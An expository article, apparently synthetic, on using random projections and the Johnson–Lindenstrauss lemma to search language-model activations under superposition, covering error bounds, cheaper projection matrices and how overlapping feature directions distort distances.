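# Random projections for searching neural network activations under superposition

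## Activations, superposition and the cost of searching them

Random projection shortens vectors, the lists of numbers that computers use to represent images, documents and other data. It multiplies each vector by a matrix of random numbers chosen without looking at the data. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this nearly preserves the distances between the points in any finite set, even when the new vectors are much shorter.

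Researchers who study the insides of language models now keep large collections of activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text. Searching for similar activations can reveal what information the model has represented about a passage. Random projection seems like an obvious way to reduce the computation this search takes, but superposition complicates its use. Superposition is the researchers' term for the way language models appear to pack more concepts into each activation than the activation has numbers.

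### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. After each layer, the network holds one vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width, d. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 2 has a width of 3,584 and 42 layers (Gemma Team, 2024).

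A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the result as a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the activation after layer ℓ is

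h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the starting vector for the bare token, each Attn term is information brought in from other tokens, and each MLP term is the output of a small network that works on one token at a time. The word "bank" therefore enters Gemma 2 with the same vector in every sentence. Some layers later its activation can also hold material about rivers or about money, depending on the words before it.

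No single entry of the residual stream has a fixed meaning. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Such a rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, so a search has to rely on these.

### Two kinds of search

People cannot interpret an activation by reading its 3,584 numbers, but they can read the text that produced it. If two passages produce similar activations, whatever the passages have in common is a clue to what those activations represent. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built a research tool on this idea in *Retrieval is Enough*. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B, stored some 26 million activations from one layer with the snippet of text around each token, and let a language-model agent query the collection.

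One of their tests used 20 copies of the model, each trained by other researchers to hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "salt", without saying it. The agent saw an activation from one copy, but not the prompt or the reply. It retrieved the ten closest stored activations and guessed the word from the theme of their snippets. Its guess was right, or close in meaning, 73% of the time. A language model trained specifically to describe activations scored 80%.

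That lookup is a neighbour query, which finds the stored activations x with the smallest distance ‖x − q‖ to a given activation q. It suits a researcher who has an activation but does not know what it contains.

Often the researcher knows what to look for and can use a direction query. This takes a vector v of length one and finds the stored activations x with the largest inner product ⟨x, v⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. One way to get a direction for "this text is legal" is to average the activations on legal sentences and subtract the average on similar sentences that are not legal. Balasubramanian and Feizi had their agent write 25 minimal-pair sentences for each of ten concepts, built directions from them this way, and scored new texts by the inner product. The scores separated texts with the concept from texts without it at 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

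Direction queries are well suited to searching training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil", and a screening method that flags training samples whose activations shift along such a direction. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to trace a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 7B had picked up late in training. Removing the flagged examples and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), this can work because scoring examples with a probe approximates a calculation of how much each example influenced the model, and is more than ten times faster.

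The benefit is not reliable, though. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that none of the methods tested, which included probes, activation-based methods and several alternatives, beat removing documents at random on most behaviours. In one trial, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% that the methods picked out did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Even when a search returns exactly the texts that match a direction, those texts may not cause the model's behaviour.

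On paper the two queries are close relatives, because

‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2⟨x, q⟩

and so, if all stored activations had the same length, the nearest one to q would also be the one with the largest inner product with q. They come apart once someone compresses the index. A neighbour query compares whole activations, and two unrelated activations usually differ in many respects at once, which puts them far apart. A direction query picks out one component, which may be a small part of the activation's length. Suppose that "this text is legal" accounts for 3% of the length of an activation, and that compression disturbs inner products by 5% of the lengths involved. Far-apart activations stay far apart. The score for legal text is worthless.

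### What an exact search costs

The collection of Gemma 2 activations serves as a running example. It has N = 26 million vectors of width d = 3,584, or about 93 billion numbers, which take up 186 GB at two bytes each. That covers one layer of a medium-sized model, and all 42 layers would take 7.8 TB. The sample is also small for the field, as Balasubramanian and Feizi estimate that comparable interpretability tools are trained on around a billion activations, which would take roughly 7.2 TB per layer at this width.

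An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. Each comparison takes d multiplications, so one query takes about 93 billion. The processor must also read all 186 GB for each query, or for each batch of queries handled together. This is tolerable for a single query, but an agent that breaks an activation into concepts one at a time, as in *Retrieval is Enough*, may need up to 25 steps per activation, and many of those steps are new searches.

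Now suppose that a random projection shortens each vector from 3,584 numbers to k = 512.

| | Full width (3,584) | Projected (512) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 93 billion | 13 billion |
| Storage at 16 bits | 186 GB | 27 GB |
| Multiplications per exact query | 93 billion | 13 billion |

Storage and the number of multiplications per search both fall by a factor of seven. Projecting each new query adds a negligible number of multiplications, under 2 million. Projecting the collection with an ordinary dense random matrix takes 26 million × 3,584 × 512 multiplications, about 48 trillion, or as many as 512 exact searches at full width. The projection saves storage immediately but, counting multiplications alone, it takes roughly 600 queries to save more work than it adds.

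Alternatives to random projection include quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits but doesn't reduce how many numbers there are, and indexes that avoid comparing the query with every vector. Random projection is appealing because it requires no training and comes with a theorem. What the theorem covers when the vectors are activations depends on how models arrange information in them.

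### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is legal" or "this word is a person's name". On the simplest account, each feature has a feature direction, a fixed vector that the model adds to the activation when the feature is present. With m features, an activation is then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where f_i is the direction of feature i, of length one, and a_i is its strength on this token, which is zero for features that are absent. Only s of the m strengths differ from zero at once, and s is much smaller than m. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

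To read feature j out of the activation, one takes the inner product with its direction:

⟨x, f_j⟩ = a_j + (the sum of a_i⟨f_i, f_j⟩ over all other features i)

If the directions are all orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other, every inner product in the second term is zero and the reading is exact. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a model of width 10,000 in a world with 10 million features. The model can give each feature it represents its own orthogonal direction if it represents ten of them, but not if it represents a million. Superposition is the latter case, with m larger than d. The second term is then interference, a false signal that one feature causes in the reading of another.

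Five features in a plane show the effect. Their directions are evenly spaced, like the spokes of a wheel, with 72° between neighbours. No two are orthogonal. The inner product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and that of two directions further apart is cos 144° = −0.81. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works out the case where features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, and the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1.

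| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the largest reading belongs to that feature, and a cut-off at 0.31 removes the rest. With features 1 and 3 present, the largest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. With all five present, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector.

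The pentagon comes from an experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they set out to demonstrate superposition, which others had already speculated about. They trained very small networks to compress several artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. In the best-known case, the network had two numbers to hold five features of unequal importance. It computed h = Wx, where x lists the strengths of the five features and the columns of W are the feature directions, and then reconstructed x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset.

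The outcome depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the network gave orthogonal directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The table shows why rarity matters. Rare features seldom occur together. If each of the five is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of inputs contain no feature, 33% contain exactly one and only 8% contain two or more. An input with a single feature is like the first row, where ReLU sets the readings of −0.81 to zero and a negative offset removes those of 0.31. A network without the ReLU cannot remove these readings in this way, and it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

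Activations in real models have far more dimensions than a plane. Two directions drawn at random in 3,584 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.017 in size, against 0.31 or 0.81 in the pentagon. If 100 other features are present at strength 1 and their interference is positive as often as negative, it adds up to about 0.17, small enough to leave a present feature clearly visible. The number of directions that fit into a space with only slight overlap grows exponentially with d, which Elhage and colleagues trace to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma therefore helps explain how a model could fit so many features into an activation, and it also justifies shortening the activation afterwards.

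Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Much current practice nonetheless assumes superposition. The most visible example is the use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers treat each direction on the list as a candidate feature and label it from the texts in which it is most active.

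Whether a searcher can safely shorten superposed activations depends on whether the guarantee about distances still holds when the vectors are sums of many overlapping feature directions, and on whether the distance that the projection preserves is the one the searcher wants. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The two cases have no feature in common, but the distance between their activations is zero, so a search would return one as the closest match for the other even if the projection preserved every distance perfectly.

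## What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published their lemma in 1984. They needed it for a theorem about extending functions from one space to another, as Freksen (2021) recounts in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*. It applies to any N points in a space of d dimensions, for any distortion ε between 0 and 1. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove a version with explicit constants. If

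k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

where ln is the natural logarithm, then there is a map f into k dimensions such that, for every pair of points x and y,

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The formula for k does not depend on the width d, and the lemma holds however the points are arranged, so it applies to superposed activations. The error applies to squared distances, so a distortion of 0.2 changes the distances by about 10%.

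### Why a random matrix works

The simplest proof uses a matrix R with k rows and d columns, whose entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/k. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) work through this proof line by line in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*. Since Rx − Ry = R(x − y), we only need to consider what R does to the difference z = x − y.

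On average, R leaves the squared length of z unchanged. Each entry of Rz is the inner product of z with a row of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance ‖z‖²/k. Because the mean is zero, the expected square of each entry equals its variance, and the k expected squares add up to ‖z‖².

Large departures from that average are rare. The ratio ‖Rz‖²/‖z‖² is an average of k independent squared Gaussian numbers, and errors in such an average tend to cancel. A standard calculation shows that the ratio exceeds 1 + ε with probability at most

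((1 + ε)e^(−ε))^(k/2) ≤ exp(−(k/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3))

The probability that it falls below 1 − ε is even smaller. Because k is in the exponent, doubling k squares the bound. At ε = 0.3, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 for k = 512 and 1 in 100 million for k = 1,024.

The last step extends this from one pair to all pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If k satisfies the formula above, each pair fails with probability at most 2/N². There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair fails is at most 1 − 1/N. This is less than 1, so there is a matrix for which no pair fails.

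A success probability of 1/N proves that a suitable matrix exists, but it is too low to rely on a single draw. Dasgupta and Gupta suggest drawing new matrices until one works. With 26 million activations, checking each draw would mean comparing about 340 trillion pairs. Making k slightly larger is easier, because the first draw is then very likely to succeed, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out. For N = 26 million, 13% more dimensions raise the probability of success to 99%.

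### The numbers for 26 million activations

For the Gemma 2 collection, ln N is about 17.1. The table lists the smallest k the formula allows and the corresponding k for a single query, where only the N distances from the query to the stored activations matter.

| Distortion ε | k for all pairs | k for one fixed query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,600 | 7,600 |
| 0.2 | 3,900 | 2,050 |
| 0.3 | 1,900 | 990 |
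| 0.5 | 820 | 430 |

The activations have 3,584 dimensions. At distortions of 0.1 and 0.2, the guarantee for all pairs requires more dimensions than that, so it gives no reason to project. It allows compression only when the distortion is at least about 0.21.

A single query needs about half as many dimensions because the union bound covers N distances instead of roughly N²/2. More queries add few dimensions, since the required number grows only logarithmically with the number of queries. A thousand queries at ε = 0.2 need about 2,850 dimensions. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes these queries without looking at R. An agent that uses earlier results from the projected index to pick its next query breaks this condition, unless the guarantee also covers the vectors it picks.

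These figures describe the worst pair, and the typical pair fares much better. The ratio ‖Rz‖²/‖z‖² has a standard deviation of

√(2/k)

which is 6% at k = 512. About 95% of squared distances then land within 12% of their true value. For the same k, the formula guarantees a distortion of only 0.71 over all pairs. The difference comes from the number of pairs, because the guarantee has to rule out an error that strikes one pair in hundreds of trillions.

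If R projects onto a random subspace and its rows are at right angles, the typical error is slightly smaller. It is 5.8% when projecting from 3,584 dimensions to 512, based on the exact variance in *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (Sao, 2026). A searcher who can tolerate some badly distorted pairs may reasonably plan around the typical error, but the lemma then no longer bounds the error in any particular search result.

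### Why a cleverer map does not help much

The requirement for k is not mainly due to a crude proof or a poor choice of matrix. Burr, Gao and Knoll (2018) showed in *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* that any method of choosing a random linear map without seeing the data needs about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² dimensions to preserve one squared length within ε, except with probability δ, when ε and δ are small. Setting δ = 1/N² gives 8 ln N/ε², which matches Dasgupta and Gupta's formula for small ε.

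Noga Alon showed in 2003 that even maps that are nonlinear or fitted to the points need at least on the order of ln N/(ε² ln(1/ε)) dimensions for some sets of points. His example is the origin and N orthogonal unit vectors. Beame (2014) explains the argument in the lecture notes *J-L Lower Bound, Communication Complexity*. If a map nearly preserves the distances, its images can be used to build a square matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of at most 4ε elsewhere. This matrix has rank at most 2k, but a matrix so close to the identity cannot have very low rank.

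*Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) removed the factor ln(1/ε) from the lower bound on k, which now matches the lemma up to a constant. The proof uses sums of a few orthogonal directions, much like the sparse sums of feature directions in an activation. Each sum has an inner product of 16ε with the directions it contains and 0 with all others. A map with distortion ε preserves enough of this gap to identify the directions in each sum from the images. If k is too small, the images cannot encode all the possible combinations. For N = 26 million and d = 3,584, the theorem applies to distortions above roughly 0.08.

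Larsen and Nelson also conjectured the order of the smallest possible k, and Jain (2026) proved it in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*. Up to a constant factor, this k is the minimum of d, N − 1 and ln(2 + ε²N)/ε², and a linear map achieves it. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the central construction, which repeatedly halves the number of dimensions while keeping the error on each pair small.

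The gain is modest for the Gemma 2 collection. At ε = 0.2 the logarithm drops from 17.1 to 13.9, and the theorem does not specify the constant in front of it. The map also has to be fitted to the stored points by a procedure that tracks every pair. A random matrix needs no data, so a researcher can draw it once and use it on activations the model has not yet produced.

These lower bounds concern the worst possible points, and real data may be easier. For instance, if the points lie in a subspace of t dimensions, Freksen reports that k of order t ln(t/ε)/ε² is enough for every vector in the subspace, however many points there are. This bound helps only when t is far below d.

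### Inner products

Direction queries rank activations by inner products, so they need a different guarantee. It follows from the one for distances through the identity

4⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖²

Suppose that x and y have length one and that R preserves both squared lengths on the right within a factor of 1 ± ε. In the worst case one is too large and the other too small, and the errors add up to

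ε(‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖²) = ε(2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖²) = 4ε

Dividing by 4 gives an error of at most ε. For vectors of other lengths, both sides scale, and the result is

|⟨Rx, Ry⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩| ≤ ε‖x‖‖y‖

The argument uses sums of vectors as well as differences. Freksen notes that adding the negative of every vector to the set covers the sums, and this increases k only slightly.

The right-hand side depends on the lengths of the two vectors but not on their inner product. An inner product close to ‖x‖‖y‖ therefore has a small relative error, while one close to zero can be smaller than the error and can change sign. This happened in the earlier example, where a legal-text feature accounted for 3% of an activation's length and the error was 5%.

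The typical error has the same form. For nearly orthogonal vectors and a Gaussian R, the standard deviation of the projected inner product is about ‖x‖‖y‖/√k. At k = 512 that is 4.4% of the product of the lengths, so the 3% signal is smaller than the typical error as well as the worst-case error.

This error cannot be made proportional to the inner product itself, because every inner product of zero would then have to stay exactly zero. The map would have to keep d orthogonal vectors orthogonal, but a k-dimensional space can contain only k of them.

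### When neighbours keep their order

A neighbour query doesn't need accurate distances as such. It needs the closest activations to remain the closest. Let D₁ and D₂ be the squared distances from a query to two stored activations, with D₁ smaller. In the worst case the projection stretches D₁ to (1 + ε)D₁ and shrinks D₂ to (1 − ε)D₂. Sao points out that a distortion of ε therefore guarantees their order exactly when

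(D₂ − D₁)/(D₁ + D₂) > ε

At ε = 0.2, the lemma guarantees that two distances keep their order only if the larger squared distance is more than 1.5 times the smaller. At ε = 0.5, it must be more than three times the smaller. Pairs with a lower ratio may well keep their order too.

Gaps of that size can be scarce in high dimensions. Kevin Beyer and colleagues described this problem, known as distance concentration, in 1999. When distances vary little relative to their average, the nearest point is hardly closer than the farthest. In a 3,584-dimensional Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction, squared distances between points typically vary by only about 2.4% around their average. Among 26 million such points, the nearest to a typical query is only about 11% closer than average in squared distance. Guaranteeing that it stays closer than an average point after projection requires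 an ε below 0.06, which takes more than 20,000 dimensions even for a single query.

For such clouds Sao calculates how often a random projection keeps two candidate neighbours in the right order. When k is much smaller than d, the probability is approximately

½ + √(k/d)/π

For 512 out of 3,584 dimensions it is 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping half the dimensions raises it to 75%.

The lemma can hold even when a projection does not preserve the order of the distances. Sao simulated 100 points in a million dimensions and projected them to 2,000. In 99% of the runs, no squared distance changed by more than 15%, yet the average correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.1 in absolute value. Another test replaced each of 100 points in 8,192 dimensions with an independent random vector in 1,024 dimensions. In 28 of 30 trials, all distances between the new vectors matched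 the old ones within ε = 0.2. The distances in both sets were all close to the same value, so they matched regardless of which vector replaced which point.

Activations are unlikely to resemble this cloud. If most of their variation lies along a few directions, their distances differ more. For a Gaussian cloud that is wider in some directions than in others, the relative spread of squared distances is √(2/r), where r, the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions with substantial variation. With r = 50, the spread is 20%. Projection to 512 dimensions adds a typical error of 6%, which would change the order of neighbours at similar distances but preserve the broad ordering. How well projection preserves the order of neighbours therefore depends on how the activations are distributed, and the lemma assumes nothing about that distribution.

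A search may also accept an activation that is nearly as close to the query as the nearest one. Under a distortion of ε, the activation nearest after projection has a true squared distance at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the smallest, which is a factor of 1.5 at ε = 0.2. The bound is useful if a few activations are much closer to the query than the rest. In a concentrated cloud, almost every activation satisfies it, so it rules out few of them.

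Piotr Indyk and Assaf Naor showed in 2007 that this weaker goal can take far fewer dimensions. It requires only that the nearest point not move much further away and that no distant point become closer than it. For a single query, the k they need depends on ε, the allowed failure probability and the doubling dimension of the data, but not directly on N. The doubling dimension measures how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover any ball of points. It is low for points near a smooth surface of few dimensions, even if the surface curves through all 3,584 dimensions of the space. For points that fill the whole space, it grows in proportion to d and the advantage disappears.

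### Cheaper matrices

A dense Gaussian matrix needs k × d multiplications per vector, or 1.8 million in the running example. Several other constructions reduce this cost.

Dimitris Achlioptas replaced the Gaussian entries with +1 or −1, chosen with equal probability, before scaling. In a second version, each entry is zero with probability 2/3 and +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each. Both versions satisfy the same bound on k as Dasgupta and Gupta's formula. The second leaves only about a third of the entries to process, using only additions and subtractions before a final rescaling.

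Nir Ailon and Bernard Chazelle went further with the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, which flips the sign of each coordinate at random and then applies a Walsh–Hadamard matrix. The entries of this matrix are all +1 or −1, arranged so that applying it takes about d log₂ d additions and subtractions. Apart from scale, these two steps amount to a rotation, so they preserve all distances exactly while mixing every coordinate into every other. A sparse random matrix then reduces the number of coordinates. A simpler variant instead keeps k of the mixed coordinates, chosen at random.

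Feature hashing needs even less computation. It randomly assigns each of the d coordinates to one of k slots, gives it a random sign and sums the signed values in each slot. The projection matrix has one nonzero entry per column, so each coordinate takes one addition.

The next table compares the number of operations required for d = 3,584 and k = 512. A multiplication and its accompanying addition together count as one operation, as does an addition on its own. The last column gives the number of exact searches needed to save as many operations as projecting the collection takes.

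| Construction | Operations per vector | Whole collection | Searches to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or dense coin flips | 1.8 million | 48 trillion | 600 |
| Coin flips with two thirds zeros | 0.6 million | 16 trillion | 200 |
| Fast transform, random coordinates kept | 49,000 | 1.3 trillion | 16 |
| Feature hashing | 3,584 | 93 billion | 2 |

The methods that need less computation have weaker guarantees. For the variant of the fast transform that keeps random coordinates, Freksen's bound on k is larger by a factor of order (ln d)⁴. At this width that factor is in the thousands, so only experiments can justify using the variant at k = 512.

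Feature hashing occasionally distorts the length of a sparse vector severely. Suppose a vector has two equal nonzero coordinates and zeros everywhere else. If the two land in different slots, which happens in 511 of 512 draws, hashing preserves the length exactly. If they land in the same slot, the squared length doubles when their signs agree and drops to zero when they differ. The standard deviation of the squared length is only 4.4%, smaller than for a Gaussian matrix, despite these large errors. But the lemma needs failure probabilities near 1/N², and 1/512 is far larger.

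A vector whose length is spread over thousands of coordinates doesn't have this problem, because its many small collisions mostly cancel. How well feature hashing preserves a vector's length depends on the ratio of its largest coordinate to that length. Freksen describes results that give the largest ratio at which feature hashing still meets a given distortion ε and failure probability δ. Daniel Kane and Jelani Nelson showed that a matrix can meet both for any vector if each column has on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε nonzero entries. With δ = 1/N² and ε = 0.2, that is about 170 of the 512 entries in a column, multiplied by an unspecified constant, so a guarantee for all pairs leaves little room for sparsity.

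This weakness matters for language models because their activations often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest. If the same two coordinates dominate the differences between activations throughout a collection, a single collision distorts almost every comparison. The random signs and the Walsh–Hadamard matrix prevent this by spreading each large coordinate evenly over the whole vector before the projection discards anything. This takes 49,000 operations per vector, less than a thirtieth of what a dense Gaussian matrix requires.

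## Distances between activations and distances between features

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma holds for any finite set of points, so it still holds under superposition. Eftekhari and Wakin (2013), in *New Analysis of Manifold Embeddings and Signal Recovery from Compressive Measurements*, likewise note that nearest-neighbour search in general works on randomly projected data without any assumption about the data's structure.

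The difficulty is that activations with different features can be close together, as in the pentagon example, and a projection preserves that closeness. However, if activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, this structure allows a stronger guarantee than the lemma gives.

### Sparse sums of feature directions

The lemma covers a finite list of points. If every activation combines at most s of m feature directions, a single random projection can cover all possible activations at once, including those the model has not yet computed. The number of dimensions it needs is of order

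s ln(m/s)/ε²

however many vectors the index stores.

This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements. A matrix has the restricted isometry property if it nearly preserves the length of every vector with at most s nonzero entries. *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) derives the property from the same probability bound used to prove the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

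The proof starts with one set of s directions. Their linear combinations fill an s-dimensional subspace, which contains infinitely many vectors, so the union bound does not apply directly. But every unit vector in the subspace is within δ/4 of one of at most (12/δ)^s representative unit vectors, where δ is the relative error allowed in a length. If the projection nearly preserves the lengths of the representatives, it also nearly preserves the lengths of all the others, because it is linear and each of the others is close to a representative. The union bound is then applied to the representatives in all the subspaces. There are at most (em/s)^s ways to choose the s directions, and the logarithm of the total number of representatives gives the formula for k.

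Two activations may contain different features, so their difference can involve 2s directions. Preserving distances therefore requires the property for 2s directions.

Baraniuk and colleagues assume that the directions are orthogonal, which superposition rules out. *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (Candès, Eldar and colleagues, 2010) extends the property to any fixed list of directions, however much they overlap. The same argument works because it relies on counting subspaces and doesn't depend on the angles between the directions.

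In their extreme case, two directions in the list are identical. Nobody can tell from an activation which of the two features produced it, but the activation can still be recovered from its projection. In a simulation, they took 400 random measurements of a radar signal with 8,192 samples. Their list held about 490,000 directions, many of them highly correlated. They recovered the signal accurately but could not recover its coefficients, which correspond to the feature strengths of an activation.

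For the Gemma 2 collection, the stronger guarantee requires too many dimensions. Suppose the layer represents m = 100,000 features, with s = 50 active on each token. There are about e^787 ways to choose 100 directions from 100,000, but only about e^33 pairs among the 26 million stored activations. The required k grows in proportion to these exponents, so covering every possible activation takes more than 20 times as many dimensions as covering the stored ones. With the explicit constants of Baraniuk and colleagues, preserving all lengths within 20% takes over 500,000 dimensions, but the activations have only 3,584. Even with five active features per token, the exponent is about 100, three times that of the stored pairs.

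Sparsity therefore gives no reason to choose a smaller k for this collection, but it does extend the guarantee to queries not chosen in advance. When an agent picks its next query based on earlier results, the guarantee for sparse sums still applies, unlike the ordinary one, as long as each query is a sparse sum of the same directions.

Matrices that take less computation to apply can provide the same coverage. Candès and colleagues note that a randomly subsampled Fourier transform has the extended property if random sign flips come before it. Krahmer and Ward (2011) proved that flipping the column signs at random turns any matrix with the ordinary restricted isometry property into one that satisfies the lemma for a fixed set of points. In *Compressive Sensing with Redundant Dictionaries and Structured Measurements*, Krahmer, Needell and Ward (2015) show that a subsampled orthogonal matrix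 can also have the extended property if its rows are different enough from the directions in the list. Researchers cannot check this condition for a language model because they don't know its full list of feature directions, so random signs are the safer choice.

### Activations on a curved surface

Activations may have a different kind of simple structure and lie near a smooth surface of t dimensions, with t much smaller than d. Eftekhari and Wakin prove that a Gaussian projection preserves every distance on such a surface within a factor of 1 ± ε, for ε up to 1/3, if

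k ≥ (18/ε²) × (24t + 2t ln(√t/(τε²)) + ln(2V²))

Here V is the volume of the surface, and τ is its reach, which is small if the surface bends sharply or passes close to itself. The formula does not contain N or d. It omits a term that matters only for extremely small failure probabilities, and it assumes that V is large enough relative to τ.

The constants are again large. For a one-dimensional closed curve of length 100 and reach 1, the formula gives a projection dimension of about 6,200 at ε = 1/3. Much smaller projections can work in practice. Eftekhari and Wakin illustrate this with a pulse that slides along a signal of 1,024 samples, tracing out a curve. A random projection to three dimensions still sends each position of the pulse to a different point.

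*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to image classifiers. If the activations lie in a flat subspace of t dimensions, t random projections are enough to reconstruct them exactly. A classifier that receives only these projections can therefore match the original network, even though no single projection corresponds to a meaningful concept. We would need to measure language-model activations to find out whether their dimension is also this low.

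### Superposition as a first projection

Collect the m feature strengths of a token in a vector a, and write the feature directions as the columns of a matrix F with d rows. The activation is then

x = Fa

so superposition is itself a linear map from m dimensions to d. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe it this way and give an example from a vision network. The network's representation of an elephant, added to its representation of a pink ball, approximates its representation of an image with both.

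If the feature directions were random, F would be a random projection, and the lemma would apply to it. Distances between activations would then be close to distances between the vectors of feature strengths. An index that multiplies the activations by R applies a second random projection to the result of the first:

Rx = RFa

The second projection causes most of the error. After the first projection, from 100,000 dimensions to 3,584, the inner product of two different features' directions is typically 0.017 in size. After the second, from 3,584 dimensions to 512, it is typically 0.047. It would be about 0.044 even if the directions were orthogonal before the second projection.

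Language researchers once built representations like this on purpose. Random indexing, which Pentti Kanerva, Jan Kristoferson and Anders Holst presented in 2000 and Magnus Sahlgren later developed, assigns a random label vector to each context where words can occur. A word's vector is the sum of the labels for every context in which it appears. This gives the same result as multiplying a long list of the word's counts in each context by a random matrix, without having to store the list. Adding a context requires only a new label and doesn't lengthen the vectors.

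Random labels are nearly orthogonal, so two words have similar vectors only if they occur in similar contexts. A neural network learns its feature directions, and these need not be nearly orthogonal.

### How overlapping directions change distances

Let x = Fa and y = Fb be the activations of two tokens. Multiplying out the sums gives

⟨x, y⟩ = (the sum of a_i b_j⟨f_i, f_j⟩ over all i and j) = aᵀGb

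where G = FᵀF is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all feature directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, and the others measure how much two directions overlap. The squared distance between the activations is

‖x − y‖² = (a − b)ᵀG(a − b)

If G were the identity matrix, this would equal ‖a − b‖², the squared distance between the tokens in feature space. But G has rank at most d and the m × m identity has rank m, so G cannot be the identity under superposition.

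Take three tokens, A, B and C, which each contain a single feature at strength 1. The three features are different, so every pair of tokens is √2 ≈ 1.41 apart in feature space. Now suppose that the feature directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.8 and that both are orthogonal to the direction for C.

| Pair | Distance in feature space | Distance between activations | Typical range after projection to k = 512 |
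|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
| A and C | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.37–1.46 |
| B and C | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.37–1.46 |

The distance between A and B shrinks from 1.41 to √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63 before projection. The projection approximately preserves this smaller distance, so increasing k brings the projected distance closer to 0.63 and does not recover the original 1.41.

Overlap can also reverse the order of neighbours. Suppose a query contains features 1 and 2, one stored token contains features 1 and 3, and another contains features 4 and 5. The first token shares half of the query's features and the second shares none. If f₄ has a cosine of 0.8 with f₁, f₅ has a cosine of 0.8 with f₂, and all other pairs are orthogonal, the squared distances from the query are as follows.

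| Stored token | Features shared with the query | Squared distance in feature space | Squared distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Features 4 and 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |

The token that shares no feature with the query is the nearer neighbour. A projection with a distortion below (2.0 − 0.8)/(2.0 + 0.8) = 0.43 is certain to preserve this ranking, by the condition for keeping two distances in order. A more accurate projection therefore makes the index return this token more reliably.

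### Networks with the same features can look different

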